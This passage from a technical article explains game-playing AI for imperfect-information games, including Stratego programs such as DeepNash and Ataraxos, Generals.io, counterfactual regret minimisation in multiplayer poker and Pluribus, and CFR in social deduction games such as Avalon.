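(1 − ηλ)² + 3η²,

which is less than 1 if η is below 2λ/(3 + λ²). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the gap shrinks to less than a fifth of its size in 50 steps. A weaker penalty needs smaller steps. For λ = 0.05, η has to be below about 0.033.

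In that example the reference happened to be the equilibrium. Usually nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, and the penalty leaves a bias. In the version of the game in which Scissors counts double, the equilibrium is to play Rock and Paper 40% of the time each and Scissors 20%. With a reference of one third each, play settles on a different strategy. The program can make that strategy its new reference and train again. The table shows what happens when λ = 1 and the penalty is half the squared distance from the reference:

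| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's winnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 |
| After one round of training | 42.9% | 35.7% | 21.4% | 0.071 |
| After two | 41.3% | 39.8% | 18.9% | 0.036 |
| After three | 40.0% | 40.4% | 19.6% | 0.009 |

The penalty damps the cycling within a round, and moving the reference gradually removes the bias.

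### Stratego and DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The opponent sees where the pieces stand but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, both players learn their ranks, and the stronger piece usually wins. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l'IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026), the game has more than 10³³ possible starting arrangements and a game tree of about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as in Go.

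ReBeL and Student of Games need a probability for every private state. Hold'em has 1,326 per player, but a computer listing a billion Stratego arrangements a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ years to list them all. Obscuro's list of possible positions would be just as impractical at the start of a Stratego game. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, quotes the computer scientist Gabriele Farina as saying that techniques developed for games like poker "definitely could not scale" to Stratego.

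DeepMind's 2022 program DeepNash used the moving reference. *Stratego Master*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says DeepNash was rewarded for staying close to a reference policy, which its designers updated during training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a network with four outputs. One estimates the value of the position, another sets up the pieces, and the other two choose which piece to move and where. DeepNash did not look ahead during play. Google DeepMind (2022) presented this as a deliberate choice, because Stratego was too complex for tree search.

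DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games against itself, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*. It learned to bluff with weak pieces and to sacrifice pieces for information. It won 97.1% of games against other programs and 84% against expert humans, and in April 2022 it ranked third on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer predicts that it would also do very well at the World Championship. De Boer is not an independent judge, because he helped develop and evaluate DeepNash, but the Gravon ranking supports his prediction.

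### Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced Ataraxos in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025). It played well above the level of the best humans. *Nature* published the work in September 2026. Ataraxos uses separate networks to set up the pieces, to play and to predict what the opponent's pieces are.

The set-up network places one piece at a time and learns only from whether its arrangements win or lose, according to chrisg777's notes on Sokota's November 2025 lecture. It and the network that plays the game both learned entirely through self-play. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, gives a total of 163 million games. To prevent cycling, the program made large changes to its strategy early in training and small ones later. Going by the Rock-Paper-Scissors formula, this could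 help, possibly because large steps learn fast but need a strong penalty to stay stable, while small steps work with a weak penalty, which leaves less bias.

The third network, called a belief model, estimates what the hidden pieces are from how the opponent has moved them. Some deductions are certain, such as that a piece that has moved cannot be a bomb or the flag. Others depend on how people bluff, since a player may advance a weak piece boldly to make it look strong.

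Before each move, Ataraxos draws a sample of plausible arrangements from the belief model and plays out its candidate moves in each one. The sampling error depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of possible arrangements. With 1,000 random samples, an estimate of a 50% chance of winning is typically off by 1.6 percentage points, whether there are a million arrangements or 10³³. A larger sample can't correct errors in the belief model, such as wrongly ruling out a bomb.

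Actu Alt Plus reports that the researchers treat this search as a short extra round of self-play training on the current position. The approach resembles the update-equivalence framework that Sokota and Farina proposed in 2023, and neither has to solve a subgame covering everything the opponent might think possible.

### Fifteen wins to one

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. Between equal players, a result this lopsided in 16 decisive games would occur only about once in 1,900 series. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 World Championship.

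According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Niemeijer knew that the program played a fixed strategy and would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness and keep using it. De Boer considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. A person playing 20 different opponents of the same strength would not have had this advantage.

The program was also much cheaper than its predecessor:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
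|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 specialised chips for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, plus four for four days |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | less than $8,000 |

The Ataraxos team estimated the cost of DeepNash themselves, at 2025 prices. Much of the saving came from a simulator that runs on graphics cards and plays millions of moves a second. Ataraxos also needed 34 times fewer games, which faster simulation doesn't explain, so its training method must have made better use of each one. It also looked ahead during play, an advantage DeepNash did not have.

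InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the same design also beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with eight pieces on each side, and the best programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game for three. It also mastered Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Only Barrage is a two-player zero-sum game. In the other two, even CFR isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium, so strong results there are evidence that the training method is flexible, not that it reaches equilibrium play.

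### Generals.io

Generals.io is a fast online war game in which players build up armies and try to capture the enemy general. Players see only the squares they own and the squares next to those. Charles University's *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* explains that a scoreboard shows roughly how much land and how large an army the enemy has, but not where the army or the general is. Players have hundreds of legal actions at each move, and a game can easily last a thousand moves.

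*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier program that first learned by imitating recorded games and then played against itself, with extra rewards for progress during the game. The program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) learns from wins and losses alone, through plain policy-gradient self-play. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public two-player ladder.

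It also beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18. It was clearly stronger than the first opponent, but the second result is less certain, because equal players would produce a margin at least that wide about one time in 15.

Straka and colleagues tested which parts of the training mattered. Training only on the actions that had done best compared with expectations halved the computation needed for each training iteration. The program also consistently played better with a running average of its network weights than with the latest weights. This average favours recent versions and may smooth out some of the swings of self-play, but it is different from the average strategy that CFR's proof requires.

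Two of the researchers had helped develop the methods that this program does not use. Martin Schmid worked on DeepStack and Student of Games, and Viliam Lisý created the local best response test that exposed the weaknesses of earlier poker programs.

### Measuring exploitability instead of wins

Many researchers believed that plain reinforcement learning fails in games with hidden information, so they built more specialised methods. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested three families of these methods in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Fictitious play methods learn to beat the average of the opponent's past strategies. Double oracle methods build a collection of strategies by repeatedly adding a best response to a mixture of those already in it. The third family, which includes Deep CFR and ESCHER, combines neural networks with CFR.

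Rudolph and colleagues compared these with general-purpose policy gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the strategy can change in one update. PPO usually also rewards randomness, which works like a penalty for moving away from equal probabilities. They expected PPO to do well because of earlier results with magnetic mirror descent, which limits the size of each update and pulls the strategy towards a reference strategy.

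The researchers wrote software to compute exact exploitability in five games that are large by research standards but small enough for a computer to search completely. One is phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's marks. They then completed more than 7,000 training runs, the largest comparison of its kind. None of the three specialised families did better than the general-purpose methods.

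This is better evidence about equilibrium play than any match against a champion, because exploitability accounts for every possible opponent. However, it covers only games of moderate size, and MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* notes that the work concerns two-player zero-sum games. The comparison also included only methods that train neural networks, which leaves out ordinary CFR with its table of regrets. Computing exact exploitability requires going through the whole game, and a computer that can do that can often run ordinary CFR as well. The results are a reason to prefer policy gradients to neural versions of CFR when a table won't fit in memory, but they don't show that policy gradients are more accurate than ordinary CFR.

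### Why beating a champion isn't enough

Stratego is far too large for anyone to calculate Ataraxos's exploitability. Ataraxos's record against Niemeijer shows that one exceptional player couldn't find a reliable weakness in 20 games. But if one of the 10³³ starting arrangements beat Ataraxos every time, a human opponent would almost certainly never try it.

Poker programs that had lost very little to their rivals lost heavily to local best response, so results against rivals can greatly understate exploitability. Researchers could run a similar test in Stratego by freezing Ataraxos's strategy and training a new program solely to beat it. Any average gain it made would be a lower limit on Ataraxos's exploitability. If the new program gained nothing, that would be encouraging, but a better-trained opponent might still succeed.

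A program can be superhuman without playing close to equilibrium, because it can win by making fewer outright mistakes than people do. That may be enough for someone who wants to win tournaments, but it is less reassuring for anyone who expects opponents to study the program for years or train their own programs against it.

### Where CFR is still the better choice

In games small enough for a table, such as one-die Liar's Dice and even limit hold'em, CFR has a proof of convergence and a way to check the result. A table also makes it easier to get probabilities exactly right, which matters because a small error in one of them can lose a player much of their advantage. In Kuhn poker, the second player should bet the Jack one time in three after a check. If they bet it 40% of the time, the first player can call every bet with the Queen and check every King to invite a bluff. This earns the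 first player an extra 0.022 chips per hand, two-fifths of the 0.056 that the second player should win on average. A neural network has to get many such probabilities right at once, and adjusting it for one situation also changes its play in others.

Policy gradients have also had weaker guarantees. CFR weights regrets so that it keeps improving decisions the player's own strategy rarely reaches. A policy gradient program learns from the decisions it reaches, so it learns little about those it rarely reaches. A reference strategy that gives every action some probability helps, because the penalty for moving away from it makes the program less likely to drop any action completely.

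In return, the program can learn from single plays without dividing the results by small probabilities, which outcome-sampling CFR has to do. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) shows that a method can keep this advantage and still have a guarantee. It gives the first proof that a policy gradient method can approach a regularised Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

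The proof covers the best strategy that appears during training, which need not be the last one, and the penalty can leave a bias.

The newer methods still rely on ideas from regret minimisation. Policy gradients learn from an action's advantage, which is how much more the action earns than the player's current mixture of actions. At a single decision, this equals the action's regret for one round of regret matching. Magnetic mirror descent builds on mirror descent, a standard family of rules for keeping regret low, by adding a pull towards a reference strategy. Exploitability, the measure by which Rudolph and colleagues found policy gradients competitive, is the sum of the two players' regrets when both strategies stay fixed.

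## What changes with three or more players, or when interests overlap?

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can compute an equilibrium alone and use it safely against anyone. This is no longer true when players can gain or lose together. For example, suppose two players have 10 chips to divide, and each secretly names a share. If the shares add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

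It is an equilibrium for one player to ask for 7 and the other for 3, because either would get nothing by asking for more. The reverse is also an equilibrium. But if each player follows the equilibrium they prefer, both ask for 7 and get nothing. If each follows the one the other prefers, both ask for 3 and four chips go unclaimed.

Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, and it also arises with more players. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* gives the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks an equilibrium independently, they are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

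### Low regret without an equilibrium

Suppose the two players in the demand game alternate between 7–3 and 3–7. Each gets 5 chips per round on average. A player who always asked for 7 would get 7 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 3.5. No other fixed demand would earn more. Neither player has any regret, so this pattern of joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The pattern works only because the players change their demands together. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) compares this coordination to traffic lights. In self-play, shared training history can coordinate the players in the same way, but a new opponent has no access to that history.

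CFR stores each player's average strategy, not the joint pattern. Here, each average strategy is to ask for 7 half the time and 3 half the time. If both players mix like this independently, the four combinations of demands are equally likely, and a player gets 0, 7, 3 or 3, for an average of 3.25. Always asking for 7 would average 3.5, so each player could gain 0.25 by deviating, and the two average strategies are not an equilibrium.

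*Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to show that CFR's average strategies may not even form a coarse correlated equilibrium. The paper's simplest remedy is to draw a complete plan for each player in every iteration and record which plans occurred together. This record approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, but players need a shared signal to follow it. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation to the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in games with three players, or with two players and chance events.

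What CFR learns in the demand game can depend on whether the players update simultaneously or in turn. Suppose the only possible demands are 7 and 3, and both players start by choosing each half the time. If they update simultaneously, their strategies are always identical, so they can never settle on 7–3. Their average strategies approach a third equilibrium, in which both ask for 7 with probability 4/7 and earn only 3 chips on average. If they update in turn, the first player switches to 7, because it earns 3.5 chips on average against an opponent who still chooses each demand half the time, while asking for 3 earns 3. The second player can then do no better than ask for 3, so whoever updates first gets the larger share.

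The problem is milder when players' interests conflict almost completely. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, proved that if the sum of two players' payoffs always stays within δ of some constant, CFR's average strategies come within 2δ of an equilibrium. In the demand game the sum ranges from 0 to 10, so δ is 5 and the bound is 10 chips, which is too loose to be useful. But Gibson also tested a shortened hold'em with extra rewards or penalties for the winner or loser. CFR came much closer to equilibrium than the theorem guarantees, and it clearly failed to converge in only one version, with adjustments of 35%.

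### Why equilibria become harder to compute

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy maximises a player's worst-case winnings, so a program can compute each player's strategy separately, in polynomial time. In other games, an opponent's best response isn't necessarily the one that hurts the player most, so the program has to find strategies for all the players together.

This problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD. A typical PPAD problem involves a huge network of one-way paths, in which each point has at most one way in and one way out. Given a point with a way out but no way in, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the given point can't loop back to a point that already has a way in, and in a finite network it has to stop somewhere. But the path may be exponentially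 long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Similarly, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but the proof that one exists doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

A three-player game can be this hard even if it is zero-sum. Ganzfried and colleagues point out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a dummy player who makes no decisions and loses whatever the other two win between them. According to Brown and Sandholm, even approximating an equilibrium is hard in theory, and the best method guaranteed to find one in games with more than two players can handle only a few strategies per player.

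### Two players against one

A Nash equilibrium does not protect a player when several others deviate at once. *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) illustrates this with a game in which three players each put in one chip and secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, they get their chips back. If only two match, those two split the third player's chip.

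Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium. But if two players always choose heads while the third still chooses at random, the third loses half a chip per round on average and the other two gain a quarter each. Neither of the two could have gained by switching to heads alone. The third player can stop the losses by also choosing heads, unless the other two share a random signal that lets them switch between heads and tails together.

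### Pluribus

Despite these problems, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Nobody had proved that its method would find an equilibrium, or that an equilibrium would win. Brown and Sandholm argued that the goal in six-player poker should be to beat strong human players consistently, not to compute a particular kind of equilibrium.

Like Libratus, Pluribus starts with a blueprint strategy for an abstract version of the whole game. It computed the blueprint through self-play with a sampling form of CFR, reducing the weight of the earliest iterations and usually skipping actions with very negative regret. The computation took eight days on a 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

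Pluribus usually follows the blueprint in the first betting round. After that, it searches for a better strategy during play, treating every hand in the current round separately and grouping similar hands only in later rounds. It computes a strategy for every hand it could hold, so that its bets don't reveal its cards. The search starts from hand ranges that assume everyone has followed Pluribus's computed strategy so far, which is the assumption behind the "unsafe" solving that can fail badly in two-player games.

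The search also needs values for the positions where it stops. DeepStack's approach and Libratus's method of solving to the end of the game both take more computation as the number of players grows. Pluribus instead lets each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it: one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often.

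In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if a program assumes that its opponent will play each action a third of the time, always playing Rock looks as good as any other strategy. But if the opponent can choose a strategy that favours Paper, always playing Rock does badly, so the program has to mix its actions.

During play Pluribus ran on two processors, compared with 100 for Libratus, and took about 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself. It played professionals in two formats, and every participant had won more than $1 million at poker:

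| | Five professionals and one Pluribus | One professional and five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 13, taking turns over 12 days | Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias |
| Hands | 10,000 | 5,000 each |
| Pluribus's average win (mbb per hand) | 48 | 32 |
| Standard error | 25 | 15 |

The AIVAT method has already removed much of the luck from these figures. In the first format, the professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. They played under fixed aliases, so they could study each other's habits and Pluribus's without knowing who was who. In the second format, each professional received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000.

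Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus's win rate was lower than those of Libratus and DeepStack in two-player poker, though Brown and Sandholm consider 48 mbb very high for the six-player game. Neither format's result is overwhelming by itself, since a break-even program would do as well as Pluribus about 2.8% of the time in the first format and 1.4% in the second. It would be much less likely to do so in both.

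In the first format, five players use different strategies from Pluribus at once, and a Nash equilibrium gives no protection against that. In the second, only one player does, which is the case a Nash equilibrium covers, and neither professional found a profitable way to deviate.

Pluribus learned without human games, and it plays differently from professionals in some ways. For example, it much more often opens the betting in a new round after ending the previous one with a call. Playing differently from everyone else did Pluribus no obvious harm in poker, but it could be disastrous in the demand game or any game that relies on human conventions.

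### Little room for collusion

Pluribus may have succeeded because poker players have few opportunities to gang up on someone. The rules forbid them to share cards or agree on a plan, and most hands quickly come down to two players. Abou Risk and Szafron had four programs each play three-player limit hold'em against copies of itself, and found that between 52% and 70% of hands had only two players left by the flop. The rest of such a hand is a two-player zero-sum game, for which CFR's guarantee holds, although the players' ranges still depend on what happened while three were playing.

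The researchers tried to exploit this by computing separate, more detailed strategies for the common two-player situations. This improved a program that distinguished only between above-average and below-average hands, but it made a stronger program slightly worse, perhaps because they had to guess which hands the players would still hold.

The matches against Pluribus don't show how it would cope with collusion. The professionals did not know who else was playing, and the copies of Pluribus couldn't deliberately cooperate because they didn't know who their opponents were. Two people secretly working together might still be able to exploit it, as in the heads-and-tails game.

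### Fewer outright mistakes

A second explanation is that CFR learns to avoid strategies that are bad whatever the opponents do. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy always earns more. In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the Jack and folding the King are dominated actions. Once the second player stops making these mistakes, the first player should never open by betting with the Queen, because the second player would fold the Jack and call with the King.

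Gibson proved that CFR eventually stops using strictly dominated actions, including those that become dominated only after other actions are eliminated. The proof requires that opponents keep reaching the relevant decisions often enough, and that the program rarely reaches a decision where no action has positive regret. A coarse correlated equilibrium can still include strictly dominated actions, and in one of Gibson's examples a player chooses one a quarter of the time. Stricter kinds of correlated equilibrium rule this out.

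Avoiding these three mistakes can be enough to do well in a small game. Gibson ran a Kuhn poker tournament with six strategies, one of which avoided them and otherwise acted at random. It won an average of 0.043 chips per hand, while three equilibrium strategies won between 0.033 and 0.036. It also broke even against each of those equilibrium strategies.

The explanation is less convincing for hold'em. Ganzfried (2020) says in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that only a very small fraction of the actions in hold'em are dominated, and Gibson leaves open how much the theory explains in large games. Eliminating dominated actions also can't solve the selection problem. In the demand game with only 7 and 3 available, neither demand is dominated, so CFR has nothing to eliminate.

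Gibson's results led to a practical improvement. With three or more players, no convergence proof favours CFR's average strategy, and an average of two reasonable strategies can be dominated even if neither strategy is. Gibson therefore suggested using the latest strategy instead. In three-player limit hold'em, the average strategy won 25 mbb per hand from earlier champions after 20 days of computation. The latest strategy did better after five days and used half the memory. The average is still the safer choice in two-player zero-sum games.

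### Poker as a set of two-player games

MacQueen and Wright offer a third explanation. Some multiplayer games are collections of two-player games in which a player uses the same strategy against each opponent and adds up the results. If each two-player game has a constant total payoff, the average strategies from any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, so players no longer need a shared signal.

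That still doesn't make an equilibrium strategy safe. Suppose two players can each attack the other or a third player, who can either defend or relax. If the first two attack each other, the third can relax, and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But if both attack the third player instead, the third loses to both. We can see this danger in the smaller games, where each of the first two players would do better against the third by attacking.

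MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, that the players' strategies must also be close to equilibrium in each two-player game. They define a strategy's vulnerability as how much less it earns against the worst possible opponents than it did in training. With *n* players, they prove that

vulnerability ≤ (*n* − 1)γ + 2δ,

where δ is the largest difference between the real payoffs and those of the two-player games added together. The other quantity, γ, is the most a player could gain by deviating in any one of the two-player games. Both are zero in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game at equilibrium. The game with heads and tails does not split up well, because whether it helps to match one player depends on what the other chooses. Its δ is at least half a chip.

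Eliminating dominated actions can make a game easier to split into pairs of players. In one of MacQueen and Wright's examples, a player with a bad card can win the pot only if both opponents fold good cards. The game doesn't split into pairs because the payoff depends on the two opponents together. But folding a good card is dominated, and without that action the game splits exactly.

They tested the idea on three-player Leduc hold'em, which has eight cards and two betting rounds. They trained 900 strategies with CFR+, starting from slightly different regrets, and divided them into 30 groups. A second program then searched for two-player games that matched the payoffs within each group. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which limits vulnerability to about 0.026, about 2.5 times the vulnerability they measured. In a tiny version of Hanabi, where players trained separately often misunderstand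 each other, δ and γ were both much higher.

These results cover only opponents that also trained with CFR+. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of multiplayer hold'em also stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into two-player games, but hold'em is too large for them to check.

### Does CFR find equilibria in three-player poker?

Abou Risk and Szafron were the first to report tests of CFR in multiplayer poker. They used three-player Kuhn poker with four cards and three-player Leduc hold'em. The table compares their results with MacQueen and Wright's. The last column gives the most any player could gain, in antes per hand, by deviating alone.

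| Game | Year | Algorithm | Iterations | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | 2010 | CFR | 100 million | 0.004 |
| Leduc | 2010 | CFR | 100 million | 0.130 |
| Leduc | 2023 | CFR | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| Leduc | 2023 | CFR+ | 1,000 | 0.013 |

For years, researchers cited the 2010 Leduc result as evidence that CFR fails in all but the smallest multiplayer games. The newer figures are the worst of 30 runs for CFR and 900 for CFR+, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. It is unclear why the results differ. Abou Risk and Szafron used CFR to estimate the best responses, but an imperfect best response would understate the gain.

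CFR also did well in competitions long before Pluribus. Abou Risk and Szafron's programs came first and second in three-player limit hold'em at the 2009 computer poker competition, and Gibson's won both three-player events in 2012. Their opponents were other programs of uncertain quality, so these results are weak evidence of how close the strategies were to equilibrium.

Ganzfried and colleagues tested the value of an equilibrium more directly by entering an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker in a tournament against ten programs from a university class. It came first, and a second equilibrium strategy did almost as well. The choice of equilibrium mattered far less than in the demand game, although the researchers had picked both strategies from a range that earlier work had identified as especially robust.

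### Fictitious play against CFR

CFR may not be the best way to approximate an equilibrium in multiplayer games. Ganzfried compared it with basic fictitious play, which always responds to the others' average strategies so far, on games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. The table shows the results with ten actions per player. The last two columns give the most any player could gain by deviating, averaged over at least 10,000 games.

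| Players | CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|
| 2, zero-sum | 0.0028 | 0.0046 |
| 2, general-sum | 0.0125 | 0.0124 |
| 3 | 0.0596 | 0.0557 |
| 4 | 0.0832 | 0.0666 |
| 5 | 0.0635 | 0.0434 |

Both algorithms ran for 10,000 iterations, except in the five-player games, where they ran for 1,000. Ganzfried tested twelve combinations that were not two-player zero-sum, including games with three or five actions. Fictitious play was more accurate in ten and tied in the other two. It also did better in six of nine comparisons on more structured five-player games, such as models of competing firms, and tied in the other three.

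Fictitious play isn't guaranteed to converge in these games either, but if its average strategies do converge, the result is an equilibrium. CFR's average strategies can converge to something that isn't an equilibrium. In the demand game, both players can have zero regret when each has asked for 7 half the time and 3 half the time. Fictitious play would respond to those averages by asking for 7, which would move the averages away from that split.

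Unlike in poker, each player in these games makes a single choice and has no private information, so CFR reduces to ordinary regret matching. Ganzfried also tested only the basic algorithm, not CFR+ or other faster versions. The results are a good reason to try fictitious play in multiplayer games, but they don't show that it would have produced a better Pluribus.

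## Can it play social deduction games such as Avalon and Werewolf?

In a social deduction game, players belong to teams, but most don't know who their teammates are. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few werewolves hide among a larger group of villagers. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and each day the survivors talk and vote to expel a suspect. The werewolves know each other, but an ordinary villager starts out not knowing anyone else's role.

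These games add two difficulties. Players have to cooperate before they know who their teammates are, and they do much of this through cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty, bind nobody and may be lies. CFR has worked better on the first difficulty. A CFR program that ignored all conversation did better than the average human player at Avalon, but researchers have had to combine CFR with a language model for Werewolf.

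### Sixty possible deals

In five-player Avalon, three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies, who know each other. One Resistance player, Merlin, also knows who the Spies are. In each of up to five rounds, players take turns proposing a team for a mission until a majority accepts one. The players on the mission then vote secretly for success or failure. Resistance players must vote for success, and a single vote for failure makes the mission fail. If three missions succeed, one of the Spies, the Assassin, guesses who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for the Spies. Merlin therefore has to guide the Resistance without being obvious about it.

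There are ten possible pairs of Spies, two choices of Assassin within each pair and three choices of Merlin, which makes 60 ways to assign the roles. A player can start in only 15 private states, far fewer than in hold'em. The player may be an ordinary Resistance member, Merlin seeing one of six pairs of Spies, or a Spy (the Assassin or the other Spy) with one of four partners.

Avalon is large for another reason. Five players make a long series of proposals and votes, and each sequence is a different history. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) calculates that the game has at least 10⁵⁶ information sets. Votes can't be merged the way similar bet sizes can, because approving a mission is very different from rejecting it.

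### How DeepRole rules people out

The program DeepRole follows the design of DeepStack. It uses CFR+ and 45 value networks, one for each of the five proposals in a round at each of the nine possible scores.

DeepStack can follow the game through public bets, but mission votes in Avalon are secret. DeepRole's tree therefore records what everyone can observe, such as the number of votes for failure, and the program deduces who must have voted which way under each assignment of roles. It updates its belief in an assignment ρ by the formula

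belief(ρ) ∝ prior(ρ) × possible(ρ) × π₁ × π₂ × π₃ × π₄ × π₅,

where each π is the probability that one player, in the role that ρ gives them, would have acted as they did. The factor possible(ρ) is 1 if the assignment fits the observed events and 0 if it contradicts them.

That factor is necessary because the other terms treat each player separately. Suppose two players go on a mission and one vote for failure appears. If both belong to the Resistance, the rules require both to vote for success, so the formula gives each of those votes a probability of 1. The product stays positive even though two votes for success contradict the result. Setting possible(ρ) to zero removes the 18 assignments in which neither player is a Spy, leaving 42. If two votes for failure appear, both players must be Spies and only six assignments remain.

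An ordinary Resistance player on a mission learns more from its result than the public does. If a two-player mission gets one vote for failure, that player knows the other member is a Spy, which reduces the role assignments that fit what the player knows from 24 to 12.

Without this deduction, CFR would calculate regrets partly from situations that can't occur. In tests between versions of the program, the version without it was the weakest, but that version also lacked a network layer that predicted the Resistance's chance of winning under each assignment of roles.

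### A silent player among people

DeepRole trained only against itself and then played on ProAvalon.com. The table shows how often the fifth player's team won, depending on who the other four were.

| Other four players | DeepRole as the fifth | A human as the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 46.9% | 38.8% |
| Humans | 60.0% | 48.1% |

The first row is based on thousands of games, so the difference is not luck. But people could normally chat, and DeepRole didn't read or write messages, so a human playing with four copies of it had nobody to talk to.

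The second row is a better test of teamwork with people, but DeepRole played only 80 of those games. It was also a Spy in 43 of them, more than the expected 32, and Spies win more often. If it had been a Spy as often as expected, its win rate would have been about 58%. A lead of ten points over the human figure would arise by chance about one time in ten. The humans also knew which player was the program, and Serrino and colleagues could not measure how skilled the humans were.

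DeepRole could identify Spies without reading the chat because proposals and votes also reveal information. When it played for the Resistance with four humans, its belief quickly settled on the true Spies in games where three missions succeeded, but it often failed to identify them in games where three missions failed.

### Teammates who can't share a coin

CFR's convergence proof doesn't cover Avalon, and the equilibrium selection problem also applies within a team. *Machine Learning in a Social Deduction Game* (Aristi Reina, Issleib and von Stengel, 2026) uses a small game to illustrate a further problem. Two teammates and their opponent each choose 0 or 1. The table shows what the team wins from the opponent.

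| | Both choose 0 | First 0, second 1 | First 1, second 0 | Both choose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent chooses 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Opponent chooses 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

If the teammates can see a coin toss that the opponent can't, they can use it to pick one of the two middle columns. They then win 5 on average whatever the opponent does. If each tosses a separate coin, they choose the same number half the time and win only 2.5 on average. Without shared randomness, their best option is to settle on one middle column in advance, which guarantees 4.

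This guarantee of 4 is the team-maxmin value, the most that teammates can secure when each randomises independently and the opponent knows their strategies. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the idea in 1997. A Nash equilibrium can be much worse for the team. For example, the players are in equilibrium when each teammate and the opponent toss separate coins, because neither teammate can improve the result alone.

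CFR averages each player's strategy separately, so, as in the demand game, it would lose any coordination learned in training. If teammates had learned to switch together between the middle columns, their payoff would fall from 5 to 2.5. Other learning methods can also settle on a poor result here. Aristi Reina and colleagues made one of the middle columns slightly worse and studied a standard model of evolution in which successful strategies spread. The model could still settle on the worse column, because both teammates would have to change at once to leave it.

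### Temple of Terror

The same researchers tested CFR on Temple of Terror, a card game that needs little conversation. Attackers try to uncover all the gold cards before defenders uncover both fire cards. At the start of each round, players look at their own cards, lay them face down and declare what they have, truthfully or not. One player then picks another, and one of that player's cards is turned over at random. The player who was picked chooses next.

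The agent used ESCHER, the form of CFR that estimates regrets from a learned value network. It could choose among seven ways of declaring cards, such as telling the truth, hiding gold or saying nothing. The defenders did not know who the other defenders were, although they do under the original rules. The table gives the agent's win rates.

| ESCHER agent's side | Against random players | Against simple human-style rules | Against trained best responders |
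|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 93.8% | 57% | 31.4% |
| Attackers | 74.65% | 39.2% | 25.7% |

The attackers' result against random players is better than it looks. If everyone plays at random, attackers win only when the last card to appear among the gold and fire cards is a fire card. With *N* gold cards, the chance of that is 2/(*N* + 2), which is 40% for three gold cards and 33% for four.

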